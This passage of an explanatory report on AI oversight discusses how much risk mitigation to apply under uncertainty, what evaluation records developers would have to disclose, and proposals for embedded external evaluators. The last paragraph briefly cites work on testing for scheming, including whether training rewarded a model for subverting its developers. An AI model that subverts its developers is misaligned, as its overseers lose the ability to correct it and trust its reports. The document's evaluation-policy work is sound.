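instead of y/X. If a developer wants to remove 20 units of risk and estimates that each unit of mitigation removes 1, with a standard error of 0.5, this rule prescribes 16 units of mitigation instead of 20.

For AI, the preference for unbiased estimates is easier to accept than the recommendation to mitigate less under uncertainty. The rule recommends less mitigation because the economists' loss function treats removing too much risk as being as bad as removing too little. A developer that fears a disaster more than an overcautious product should respond to the same uncertainty with more mitigation.

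### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can run some of these tests themselves, but most of the designs depend on records that only developers have.

| What the developer discloses | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Scores on the same test before and after each mitigation | Estimate the effects of capability and mitigation separately |
| How much mitigation each model received, when and why | Find differences that were not responses to risk |
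| Which tests influenced training or release, and how often staff consulted them | Identify metrics that are still held out |
| How many candidates there were, their scores and the reasons for withholding any | Detect selection and calculate how much it could matter |
| Results for each language and task area, with the number of runs | Compare models across areas that company policy treats alike |

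The fourth row is probably the hardest to enforce, because a training run produces many intermediate versions and a developer can't report on all of them. One natural rule would count every model that reaches a formal safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such reviews, which a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public. But this rule would let a developer keep a worrying model off the list by abandoning it before the review. Counting every training run above a certain amount of computing power would close most of that gap, because large runs are hard to hide from auditors.

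Some of this information shouldn't be public, because publishing the test requests would ruin the test and a detailed account of how a model behaves without safeguards could help attackers. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could examine the records and publish only the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that leading developers have promised evaluators access like that of employees, and argues that the evaluators should report their assessments publicly.

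Apollo Research's main complaint in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also wants developers to support specific claims about how they trained a model. The first claim in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, which nobody can check from test scores alone. An evaluator present during training could also register each candidate model before anyone knows its scores, so that the developer could not later leave it out of the count.
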